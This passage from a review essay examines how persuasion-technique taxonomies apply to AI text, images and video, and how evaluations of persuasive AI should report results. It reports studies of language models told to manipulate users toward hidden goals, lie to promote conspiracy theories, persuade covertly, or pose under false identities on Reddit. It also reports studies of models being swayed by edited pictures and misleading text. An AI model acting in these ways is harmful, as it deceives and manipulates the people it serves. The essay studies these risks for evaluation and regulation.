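The case for keeping the old lists is that they cover most of what models write. Poungpeth and colleagues found 35 of the 40 techniques on the 2024 list in AI turns, and seven of the eight strategies that Yeo and colleagues derived from AI text closely resemble older labels. Keeping the old labels also lets researchers test whether AI appeals to emotion more than Reddit users do, a comparison they couldn't make if AI had its own list.

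The old lists distinguish too little between kinds of reasoning to classify AI-written messages well. Cialdini has separate principles for liking and unity but none for giving reasons, which made sense because he was studying why people agree without weighing every fact. More than two-thirds of the AI turns in the audit contain a logical appeal, but that label covers an explanation the user asked for, a good argument for a choice she hadn't considered, and a bad argument that sounds careful. A list for AI text should separate these, much as Marwell and Schmitt separated a gift from a promise.

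A weakness of building a new taxonomy from AI text is that the list depends on the situations the researchers chose, as it did for Buss and his colleagues. The taxonomy of eight strategies has no category for favours, shortages or earlier commitments, but that doesn't show that AI never uses them. The models were writing single essays on public questions, with nothing to sell and no relationship to build. In the hotel experiment, a model that had rooms to fill quickly turned to scarcity. The essay-writing models also had permission to deceive, so their essays are a poor guide to how chatbots ordinarily behave.

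A taxonomy based on single messages also misses anything that happens over several turns. Cheng and You let models send either one message or three to another AI. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with one message and by 1.27 points with three. Larger models also varied their messages more as the exchange went on. The receiver was a small language model, so these figures don't predict how people would respond. But no label for a single sentence can capture the technique of changing approach after each reply. Skilled salespeople use this technique too, and the lists of techniques barely cover it.

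Extending the old lists is therefore the better choice, provided researchers base the additions on AI text collected in many settings. Uncertainty exploitation belongs on the lists, and logical appeal needs to be split into narrower categories. The labels for favours, shortages, crowds and credentials can stay, but a researcher who applies them to a chatbot also has to record whether the favour, shortage, crowd or credential exists and who supplied it. Earlier researchers studying human senders could often take this for granted because they had supplied things like the cola themselves.

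## Images, video and other non-text persuasion

A photograph can persuade people without making any statement. A crowd outside a shop may suggest that everyone buys there, an empty shelf that the goods are running out, and a white coat that the wearer is a doctor. Cialdini's principles cover all three because they describe tendencies in the receiver rather than wording. Most label sets, however, define techniques as things people say, and it is rarely clear which statement a picture stands for, since the empty shelf could equally suggest a badly run shop.

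The words beside a picture often decide what it means. A photograph of a crowd appeals to social proof if the caption is "They have all given" and to pity if it is "They are all still waiting", so an annotator who saw only the photograph could not choose between the two techniques. *Volta at SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Gupta, Gautam and Mamidi, 2021) describes software that looks for persuasion techniques in memes (pictures with a short text on top), and points out that a meme can mean something very different without its words or without its picture.

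### Labels for advertisements

*Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 strategies for advertising images, in nine groups. Reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and authority each have a label. Consistency appears only as foot-in-the-door, unity roughly matches "social identity", and liking has no label. The list also has seven labels for emotion and style, such as "cheerful" and "fashionable", and one for anthropomorphism, making a brand seem human so that people feel closer to it.

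Foot-in-the-door doesn't fit a single image well, because the second request has to come after the viewer has agreed to the first. Reciprocity is also an awkward fit, because viewers seldom receive anything from an advertisement unless it comes with a coupon or a sample.

Four research assistants labelled the same 500 advertisements, with an average kappa of 0.55. This figure is a better guide to whether another team would choose the same labels than the 0.72 that Kumar and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. They got 0.72 by dividing 0.55 by 0.76, the highest kappa possible given how often the assistants used each label. That maximum is below 1 because the assistants used the labels at different rates, which is itself a form of disagreement.

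Two people labelled each of the 3,000 images in the final collection, and a third settled any differences. If they saw more than three strategies in an image, they labelled only the three that covered the largest area. Area is a poor measure of importance, since the rule could drop the label for "Ends tonight" in a corner and keep the one for a large smiling face. But the average image had only 1.49 strategies, so the rule probably mattered little.

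The words and the picture in an advertisement often used different strategies. Facts and figures were the most common strategy and usually appeared in the text, so the picture could convey an emotion such as eagerness. Of the advertisements that used scarcity, 92 percent also used another strategy.

The researchers trained a model on 2,500 of the images. Its first guess matched one of the annotators' labels for 59.2 percent of the 250 test images, and its accuracy rose to 84.8 percent with three guesses. A version that could not read the advertisement's text scored 54.8 percent, but one that also lacked machine-written captions and information about symbols scored 58.0 percent. These drops, of 11 images and three images, are too small to show how much the words contributed. The model's components are now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

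### Labels for memes

*SemEval-2021 Task 6* adapts the propaganda labels used for news to cover images. Twenty of its 22 techniques can appear in words or pictures. The other two apply only to pictures: "appeal to strong emotions" and "transfer", which means linking a person or idea to something that people already admire or hate. It keeps "bandwagon" and "appeal to authority" from the news lists but still has no labels for reciprocity, scarcity or liking.

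The organisers collected 950 English memes from 26 public Facebook groups about politics, vaccines, Covid-19 and gender equality. Annotators labelled the words of each meme first and the whole meme afterwards:

| Technique | Memes with it, words only | Memes with it, words and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Smears | 263 | 602 |
| Loaded language | 489 | 492 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 57 | 91 |
| Appeal to authority | 22 | 35 |
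| Bandwagon | 5 | 5 |
| Transfer | Not applicable | 95 |
| Appeal to strong emotions | Not applicable | 90 |
| All 22 techniques | 1,642 | 2,488 |

Most of the additions probably come from the pictures, since loaded language, which depends on words, hardly increased. Some could come from annotators noticing things on a second look. Smears account for 40 percent of the additions. The pictures added no cases of bandwagon, but the memes are about political quarrels, so this is weak evidence of how often a pictured crowd works as social proof elsewhere.

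The best entry in the competition had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.581 on whole memes and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.273, because it did much worse on rare techniques. A program that labelled every meme only as a smear would have had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.354. The agreement figure of 0.83 for one annotator doesn't show how well two people would agree about a picture.

A 2024 competition again had 20 techniques for the words of a meme and 22 for the whole meme, now arranged in a hierarchy. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (2024) compares what a model can learn from a meme's words, its picture and a machine-written caption of the picture. Captions let a text classifier work on images, but the captioning model then has to interpret the picture. If it describes a doctor recommending a medicine as "a man in a white coat holds a bottle", the caption loses the appeal to authority.

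### The charity's message as a poster

Suppose the charity turns its text message into a poster. The designer replaces the two thousand neighbours with a smiling crowd on a street of terraced houses, the free cards with a hand holding a pack of cards, and the midnight deadline with a clock at five to twelve. Only "Can you spare £5?" stays in words. An annotator might label the poster like this:

| Part of the poster | Kumar and colleagues | *SemEval-2021 Task 6* | Does the old label still work? |
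|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Social proof, social identity or "cheerful" | Bandwagon or appeal to strong emotions | Ambiguous |
| Cards | Reciprocity | None | Needs a new definition |
| Clock | Scarcity | None, or perhaps appeal to fear | Ambiguous |
| "Can you spare £5?" | None | None | Unchanged, as a plain request |

The picture doesn't show that the people in the crowd have given money. They could be volunteers, or the people the charity helps. The clock suggests urgency but doesn't show what will happen at midnight, and the matching donor no longer appears. To include him, the designer would have to write something like "£5 becomes £10", which Kumar and colleagues would probably label as concreteness, their term for facts and figures.

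The cards are the hardest case. The text message went to people who were supposed to have received a set, but a poster reaches everyone who walks past, and most of them would assume the cards were for sale. A usable definition of reciprocity for pictures would have to distinguish a picture of a gift from a gift the viewer has received, and an annotator can't tell from the poster whether the viewer has received one.

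Labels for emotion are the easiest to apply to a poster. If the designer added a crying child, annotators could mark an appeal to strong emotions without any caption, even though the original message contained no such appeal. Posters usually need a picture, so turning a text into a poster can add techniques as well as obscure them.

Printing "Two thousand of your neighbours have already given" across the image of the crowd would make the social proof clear again. Annotators would then need a rule about whether the words and the crowd count as one use of the technique or two. If an image generator made the crowd, the number could be true even though the people in the picture don't exist. A photograph of hired models would also misrepresent who gave, and neither label set has a label for this.

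### How people respond to generated pictures

*PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 28,454 images, about half generated by DALL-E and the rest found through Google's image search. Each image supported one of 596 messages, such as "Do not smoke", using one of nine strategies. Eight are positive and negative versions of four themes: how others would see the viewer, how the viewer would feel, how other people would feel, and other consequences, such as harm or wealth. The ninth is bandwagon, the only strategy that closely matches one of Cialdini's principles.

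The 2,521 viewers, all Korean, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each image motivated them to follow the message. Images about the viewer's own negative feelings had the highest average, 5.83, and images about making a bad impression on others had the lowest, 3.73. Each person rated images for all nine strategies, so differences between viewers can't easily explain this result. "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19 and "Do squats" averaged 1.70, but only about four people rated each message, so differences between viewers could explain much of the difference between messages.

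Generated images scored slightly higher than those from the web, possibly because they fitted the strategies better. DALL-E could draw what a prompt described, while a Google search could only find something similar. The ratings may not predict behaviour well, since people who already did what the message recommended gave higher scores than those who didn't (5.0 against 4.3), even though they had less to change.

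Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested complete advertisements for an invented phone. Each of 800 Americans saw two advertisements based on the same principle and chose the one they preferred. People had made one of them. For the other, a language model wrote the text and the image generator Midjourney made the picture. Each principle had 200 participants:

| Principle | Chose the AI advertisement |
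|---|---|
| Authority | 63.0% |
| Consensus (social proof) | 62.5% |
| Cognition (reasons and product features) | 59.5% |
| Scarcity | 51.5% |

Overall, 59.1 percent preferred the AI advertisement. The small lead for scarcity could be due to chance, and participants' comments suggest that they distrusted urgency whoever made the advertisement. But the experiment doesn't show that scarcity persuades less than authority, because nobody chose between the two. Each principle also appears to have had only one pair of advertisements, so a single attractive picture could have produced a large lead.

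One of the researchers chose the AI versions from the output of three language models. Meguellati and colleagues argue that their result is a conservative estimate because this researcher had no training in advertising. Picking a favourite from several attempts still helps the AI, though.

The pictures may have made an important difference. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 400 people saw phone advertisements with identical pictures and different one-line texts, and they chose the AI-written lines 51.1 percent of the time. However, that experiment used GPT-3.5, a much older model. In the later experiment, a participant compared the look of an AI advertisement to "a professor's lecture room", which suggests that a setting can convey authority without any mention of credentials.

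Participants who correctly identified the AI advertisement were 21.2 percentage points less likely to have chosen it. The researchers call this a detection penalty, but they asked which advertisement was AI-made only after participants had stated their preference, so some may have assumed it was the one they liked less.

People may not click on the advertisements they prefer in a survey. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a 20-day test of advertisements on the social network X, which drew about 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Teams of people made some of the advertisements, and people working with GPT-4o made the others. The researchers found no overall difference in click rates, cost per click or viewing time. The test did not include fully automated advertisements, which could do better or worse.

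Generated pictures can also change what people choose. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to restage photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. One edit moved a wooden chair from a plain white background to a Mediterranean terrace at sunset. The study's 154 participants then saw pairs of pictures of different items, such as two hotels, and chose one from each pair. They chose original pictures in about 30 percent of the comparisons that included them, pictures edited once in 56 to 62 percent, and pictures improved over many rounds in 62 to 68 percent.

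None of Cialdini's principles clearly covers the chair on the terrace. "Transfer" comes closest, because viewers may associate the pleasure of the holiday setting with the chair. Other edits changed the thing being offered, such as putting job candidates in formal clothes or giving hotels better furniture. A traveller has good reason to prefer a better-furnished room if the picture is accurate. Cherep and colleagues treat such changes as presentation but admit that some of them could justify a different choice. In a real hotel listing, showing furniture that the hotel doesn't have would be a false claim.

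### How models respond to pictures

Companies are beginning to let AI agents shop and book on people's behalf, so persuaders have a reason to design pictures for multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Cherep and colleagues tested their edited photographs on nine such models. A single edit raised the probability that a model would choose an image by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and further rounds often added another 0.1 to 0.3.

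The researchers used feedback from Gemini 3 Flash to improve the pictures, but people and the other models also preferred the results. Editing both pictures to remove differences in background and lighting before a model compared them reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MMPersuade*, paired images and videos with established principles of persuasion and tried to persuade six models. Messages with images or video worked better than text alone, especially for misinformation. Reciprocity was the most effective strategy in commercial conversations and in those about opinions and behaviour, while credibility and logic worked best for harmful or false content.

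The result for reciprocity is hard to interpret, because a model can't use a gift and a picture of one gives it nothing to repay. The revised paper, *Seeing is Believing?*, also tested the models' actions as well as their verbal replies. It again found that images made persuasion more effective, but it doesn't single out reciprocity and reports that the best strategy depends on the context and the model. More capable models resisted harmless persuasion better but were more vulnerable to adversarial messages with images.

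Text can also make a model disregard a picture. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) describes how a coherent but misleading story led almost every model to abandon the visually obvious answer to a question about a moving train. With a simpler picture of a kite, most models gave answers that matched the picture, though repetition sometimes changed the smaller models' answers. A person looking at the train might not be fooled, so this is evidence only about models.

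### Models as judges of persuasive pictures

Testing pictures on models would be much cheaper than testing them on people, but models are still poor substitutes. Kim and colleagues asked several models to predict how individual viewers had rated an image. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.19. A smaller model trained on the study's data reached 0.25, and 0.32 on images with very high or very low ratings. Viewers disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can do.

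Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, removed most of that difficulty by keeping only the 562 image-message pairs from the same collection that all four viewers had rated either high or low. GPT-5 identified 99 percent of the persuasive images, but only 51 percent of the images it called persuasive actually were. Its overall accuracy was 69.6 percent. These figures imply that 384 of the pairs were unpersuasive, so a program that always answered "unpersuasive" would have been 68.3 percent accurate.

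Park and Kim looked for the cause using a list of visual features instead of techniques, much as Kellermann and Cole had proposed for text. The features include colour, brightness, the position of the main subject, and whether the image contains people, text or an object named in the message. Images were more likely to persuade viewers if they contained such an object and less likely if they contained text. The models also responded to the object, but they too often treated its presence as enough to make an image persuasive. A picture of devices is relevant to the message "remove unnecessary electronic devices", but it may not give viewers a reason to remove them.

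Telling the models to treat a feature as only one clue and weigh it in context reduced false alarms on average. Asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help. When Park and Kim also told GPT-5 which relevant objects were in the image, its precision fell from 51 to 46 percent. Newer models may judge better, but a developer who used GPT-5 to screen images would have rejected many harmless ones as persuasive.

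### Video and sound

There is much less evidence on generated video. Qiu and colleagues included videos, but tested them on models, not people. Two older projects studied recordings of people. *Werewolf Among Us* (2022) labels the strategies people use to persuade one another while playing a game in groups of four to six. *M2P2* (2020) uses the sound, pictures and words of debates to predict who will win and how strongly speakers will persuade their audience, but not which techniques they use. Even the survey by Bozdag and colleagues, which draws on more than 150 articles, deals mainly with English text.

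None of these studies showed people the same appeal as text, as a picture and as a video, which would be the most direct way to measure what each format adds. Video is also harder to classify than still images, because the label sets for advertisements and memes have no labels for how someone speaks. For example, an AI-generated video of a doctor who lowers her voice and looks worried may combine appeals to authority, fear and liking.

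## What evaluations of persuasive AI output should report

Suppose the charity replaces its text message with a chatbot and asks an evaluator how persuasive the chatbot is. The evaluator could count the techniques in its messages, check its claims, test whether people give more after talking to it, or find out how many people it reaches. A chatbot can score high on one of these four measures and low on another.

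| Quantity | What the charity would learn | Classifications that help | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the chatbot mentions deadlines, gifts or other donors | Machine-learning label sets and long lists of tactics | An estimate of labelling errors |
| Truth | Whether the deadlines, gifts and donors exist | Groupings by the receiver's choice, for techniques that are false by definition | The charity's records or outside sources |
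| Change | Whether people give more because of the conversation | Cialdini's principles and groupings by psychological process, which suggest what to test | A comparison group |
| Exposure | How many people meet such messages in normal use | None | Usage records |

The average effect of a persuasive chat across a whole group is the share of people who open it multiplied by the average change it causes in them, and a count of persuasion techniques measures neither. If 2 percent of the charity's supporters open the chat, and it raises their average gift by £3, the average gift across all supporters rises by 6p.

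### Rare techniques and false alarms

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 of the chatbot's turns, and 20 of them appeal to scarcity. Her detector catches 90 percent of those, or 18 turns, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,980, or about 200 turns. She would report scarcity in 2.2 percent of turns, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8 percent of her flags would be correct.

The same detector works well for a common technique. If 3,000 turns contained a logical appeal, it would find 2,700 of them and wrongly flag 140 others, so 95 percent of its flags would be right. The average score for the whole label set can therefore be high even when most flags for scarcity or threats are wrong.

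False positives also distort comparisons between chatbots. If another chatbot used scarcity in 40 turns instead of 20, the detector would flag about 235 turns instead of 218, an increase of only 8 percent when the real rate had doubled.

She could subtract the false alarms she expects, but she would have to know their rate very precisely. She would estimate 31 real cases if she assumed a rate of 1.9 percent, but only 9 if she assumed 2.1 percent. Measuring the rate that closely would take more hand-checked turns than she has.

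Reading all 218 flagged turns is easier and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't recover the two cases the detector missed. A random sample of the other 9,782 turns would probably not contain either case. She can estimate how many cases the detector misses by planting known examples among the turns and counting how many it catches.

Some published counts are low enough that they could consist entirely of false alarms. Qwen labelled five of the 10,600 turns in the donation conversations as threats, and a model that wrongly flagged one turn in 2,000 would produce about five even if nobody had made a threat. False alarms matter much less for the scarcity appeals found in 15 percent of the hotel sentences, because a 2 percent false-alarm rate could explain only a small part of them.

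### Checking the claims

Even a correct label doesn't show whether the message is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them, so user ratings can't replace a fact-check.

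Telling a model to make only accurate claims sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Evaluators should report refusals separately, because a model that refuses on one subject may still be persuasive on another.

Evaluators also have to check what a model claims about itself. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses comments from an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI accounts on Change My View between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). An annotator who saw only the comments could not have told that these identities were false.

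A message can pass a fact-check and still mislead. Arguments made of accurate claims can "mislead by omission", as a researcher points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The charity's chatbot might truthfully say that a donor will match gifts until midnight, without mentioning that another donor will match them tomorrow. To catch such omissions, the evaluator needs a list of the facts the chatbot had that a donor would want to know.

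### Manipulative cues and their success

The evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often a model used manipulative cues separately from whether people changed their minds. With advice from outside experts, the team chose eight cues from El-Sayed's taxonomy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
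- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Some participants talked to a model that the researchers had told to use these cues to pursue a hidden goal. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The topics were public policy, a choice between two investment funds, and a choice between two food supplements.

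In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained a cue when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. The next table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who began by disagreeing with the position the model or cards supported:

| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
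| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, more than three times as many replies contained a manipulative cue, but the share of people who changed sides rose by only about three percentage points, which was not significant. The instructions did make a significant difference in the supplement conversations. However, the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had tested their labelling model, so the results can't show whether cues caused that difference.

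Success also varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs or do what the model wanted when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. As in the charity conversations, though, the appeals to guilt may have been a response to resistance rather than its cause. The researchers also did not correct for multiple comparisons.

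The labels are less certain than they appear from the headline figures. On clear examples, 92.8 percent of the labelling model's flags were right, but about two in five of the clear examples contained the cue, far more than in ordinary conversation. On harder examples, 69.9 percent of its flags matched human raters' judgements. Experts reviewed a small number of the harder examples. Their agreement with the labelling model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

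In simulated conversations where the model was only helping someone decide, the labelling model found cues in 1.9 percent of replies. Even if all of those were false alarms, errors at that rate would explain only part of the 8.8 percent. The error rate might be higher, however, for one-sided arguments than for neutral advice.

The definitions also need care. The definition of "false urgency or scarcity" covers pressuring someone by emphasising a limited time, but does not require the time limit to be false. An annotator could apply the label to the charity's midnight deadline even if the matching donor were real.

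*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also measured manipulation and belief change separately. When a model had a harmful hidden incentive, people had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Raters agreed moderately well about how manipulative the conversations were (alpha = 0.61), but they rated only 17.

Cue counts predict success poorly, but developers still have good reason to reduce attempts to persuade on the most dangerous subjects. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that even a low success rate matters when a message promotes a serious crime.

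Google DeepMind (2025) bases its risk threshold for harmful manipulation on success, meaning whether someone could misuse a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. An experiment with invented supplements does not closely match those situations. Google DeepMind (2026) is exploring how to ethically test more sensitive topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

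### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In most experiments, researchers guarantee exposure by paying people to have the conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kalla then tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

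In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary), while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

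This is strong evidence against treating a laboratory effect as a forecast. An evaluator who measured the 21-point effect and assumed that covert persuasion would do the same to every user would have been badly wrong. Counting techniques would have predicted no better, because a count doesn't measure how often users raise the subject or how much they change when they do.

The covert effect may have been small on average because few people raised the policy, or because the arguments hardly moved the people who did. If one person in ten had raised it and moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would have been 0.034, the same as if everyone had raised it and moved by 0.034. In the first case, the covert arguments would have been about as powerful as the open conversation, and covert arguments about a subject that people discuss every day could be more dangerous. Evaluators should therefore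 report how many people encountered the arguments as well as the average change.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges from chatbots can compound into significant influence. In this experiment, the nudges added up to little over eight weeks, though it covered only one economic policy.

Other evidence suggests that attention is often the limiting factor. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to its chatbots. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weaker because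 many other things affect elections and polls, and because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting people's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would matter to a campaign, but it is far less dramatic than the laboratory results.

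### Why some researchers still worry

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded expert humans. They wrote that the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to win its users' attention. Kalla's experiment suggests that covert arguments would move few of them, but a one-percentage-point shift that held across 50 million users would change 500,000 answers.

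Linch argues that laboratory tests can also underestimate AI, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting it lie and impersonate people as a real manipulator would. In an OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The secret accounts on Change My View reportedly reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the lying helped. Linch still thinks AI is probably more persuasive overall than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional, mainly because its effects in the world seem so limited.

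A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot persuaded one user in 10,000 to give their savings to a fraudster, the average change in attitudes would be close to zero. This is the best reason to keep testing for serious harm after Kalla's result and to report how many people changed a great deal.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. As Germany's regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the ban applies only if four conditions are met together:

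1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. This causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban in the original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a language model has intentions. *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the law, lists the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

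The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* are not binding, and regulators have to assess each case. One example in the guidelines is a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. The Commission expects the provider to take proportionate measures before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and clear information for users.

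No existing list is enough on its own to apply this ban. A list can help with the second condition, and the eight cues and the courtroom experiment's coercive and distortive labels match it most closely. Cialdini's principles and the SemEval labels are less useful because they don't distinguish real deadlines and experts from invented ones. Even the eight cues have no label for leaving out an important fact.

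The third and fourth conditions require evidence about people. If the charity invents its midnight deadline and someone gives £5 as a result, the message is deceptive and has changed a decision, but losing £5 is probably not significant harm. If the same sentence persuades someone to put her life savings into a worthless fund, it could meet all four conditions. An annotator would give both messages the same label. The charity's lie might still be illegal, as the Commission notes that a practice outside the ban can break other laws, such as consumer protection law.

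A regulator could use a set of labels to choose which conversations to investigate, as long as someone read the flagged ones. Researchers can also test manipulative systems before release, because the Act excludes such testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A separate exclusion covers systems built solely for scientific research.

### A reporting practice

An evaluation should name its label set and version, and publish the definitions and labelling instructions. A label's name alone is not enough, because "reciprocity" can mean repaying a gift in one list and imitating someone's way of speaking in another. If a model did the labelling, the evaluation should also identify the model.

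For each label, evaluations should report the agreement between annotators, the number of examples used to measure it, and the share of flags that a person confirmed. Annotators should label the texts without seeing each other's answers.

Evaluations should also report how often persuasion techniques appear in replies written by people who had the same questions and facts. Without this baseline, even the near-universal rate of techniques in AI replies means little.

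Evaluators should check factual claims against outside sources and the information the deployer supplied. They should separately report false claims, claims they could not verify, and important omissions, because a developer would fix each differently.

An evaluation should use an outcome measure that matches the harm or benefit in question, and include a comparison group. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from a person, but neither kind changed what they decided to give, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown.

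Evaluations should also report when persuasion was measured. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, so an evaluator who measures only right after the conversation can overstate the lasting effect more than twofold.

For the charity's chatbot, an invented report might contain these entries:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
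| Label set | SITT, 58 techniques, with the labelling model and its instructions attached |
| Scarcity | 18 of 10,000 turns, after a person read all 218 flagged turns |
| Agreement on scarcity | Kappa of 0.71 between two people, on a separate test set with 60 examples |
| Human baseline | 35 of 10,000 turns by canvassers with the same facts |
| Claims | 15 of the 18 deadlines match the charity's records |
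| Outcome | Average gift 12p higher than after a neutral conversation |
| Exposure | 1,700 of 100,000 supporters replied |

From this, but not from the scarcity count alone, the charity can work out that the chatbot raised about £204 more than neutral conversations would have (1,700 × 12p) and that it invented three deadlines.

A small team that can't afford an experiment on donors can still publish a useful count of techniques, as long as it reports the result as a rate of attempts rather than a measure of persuasiveness.
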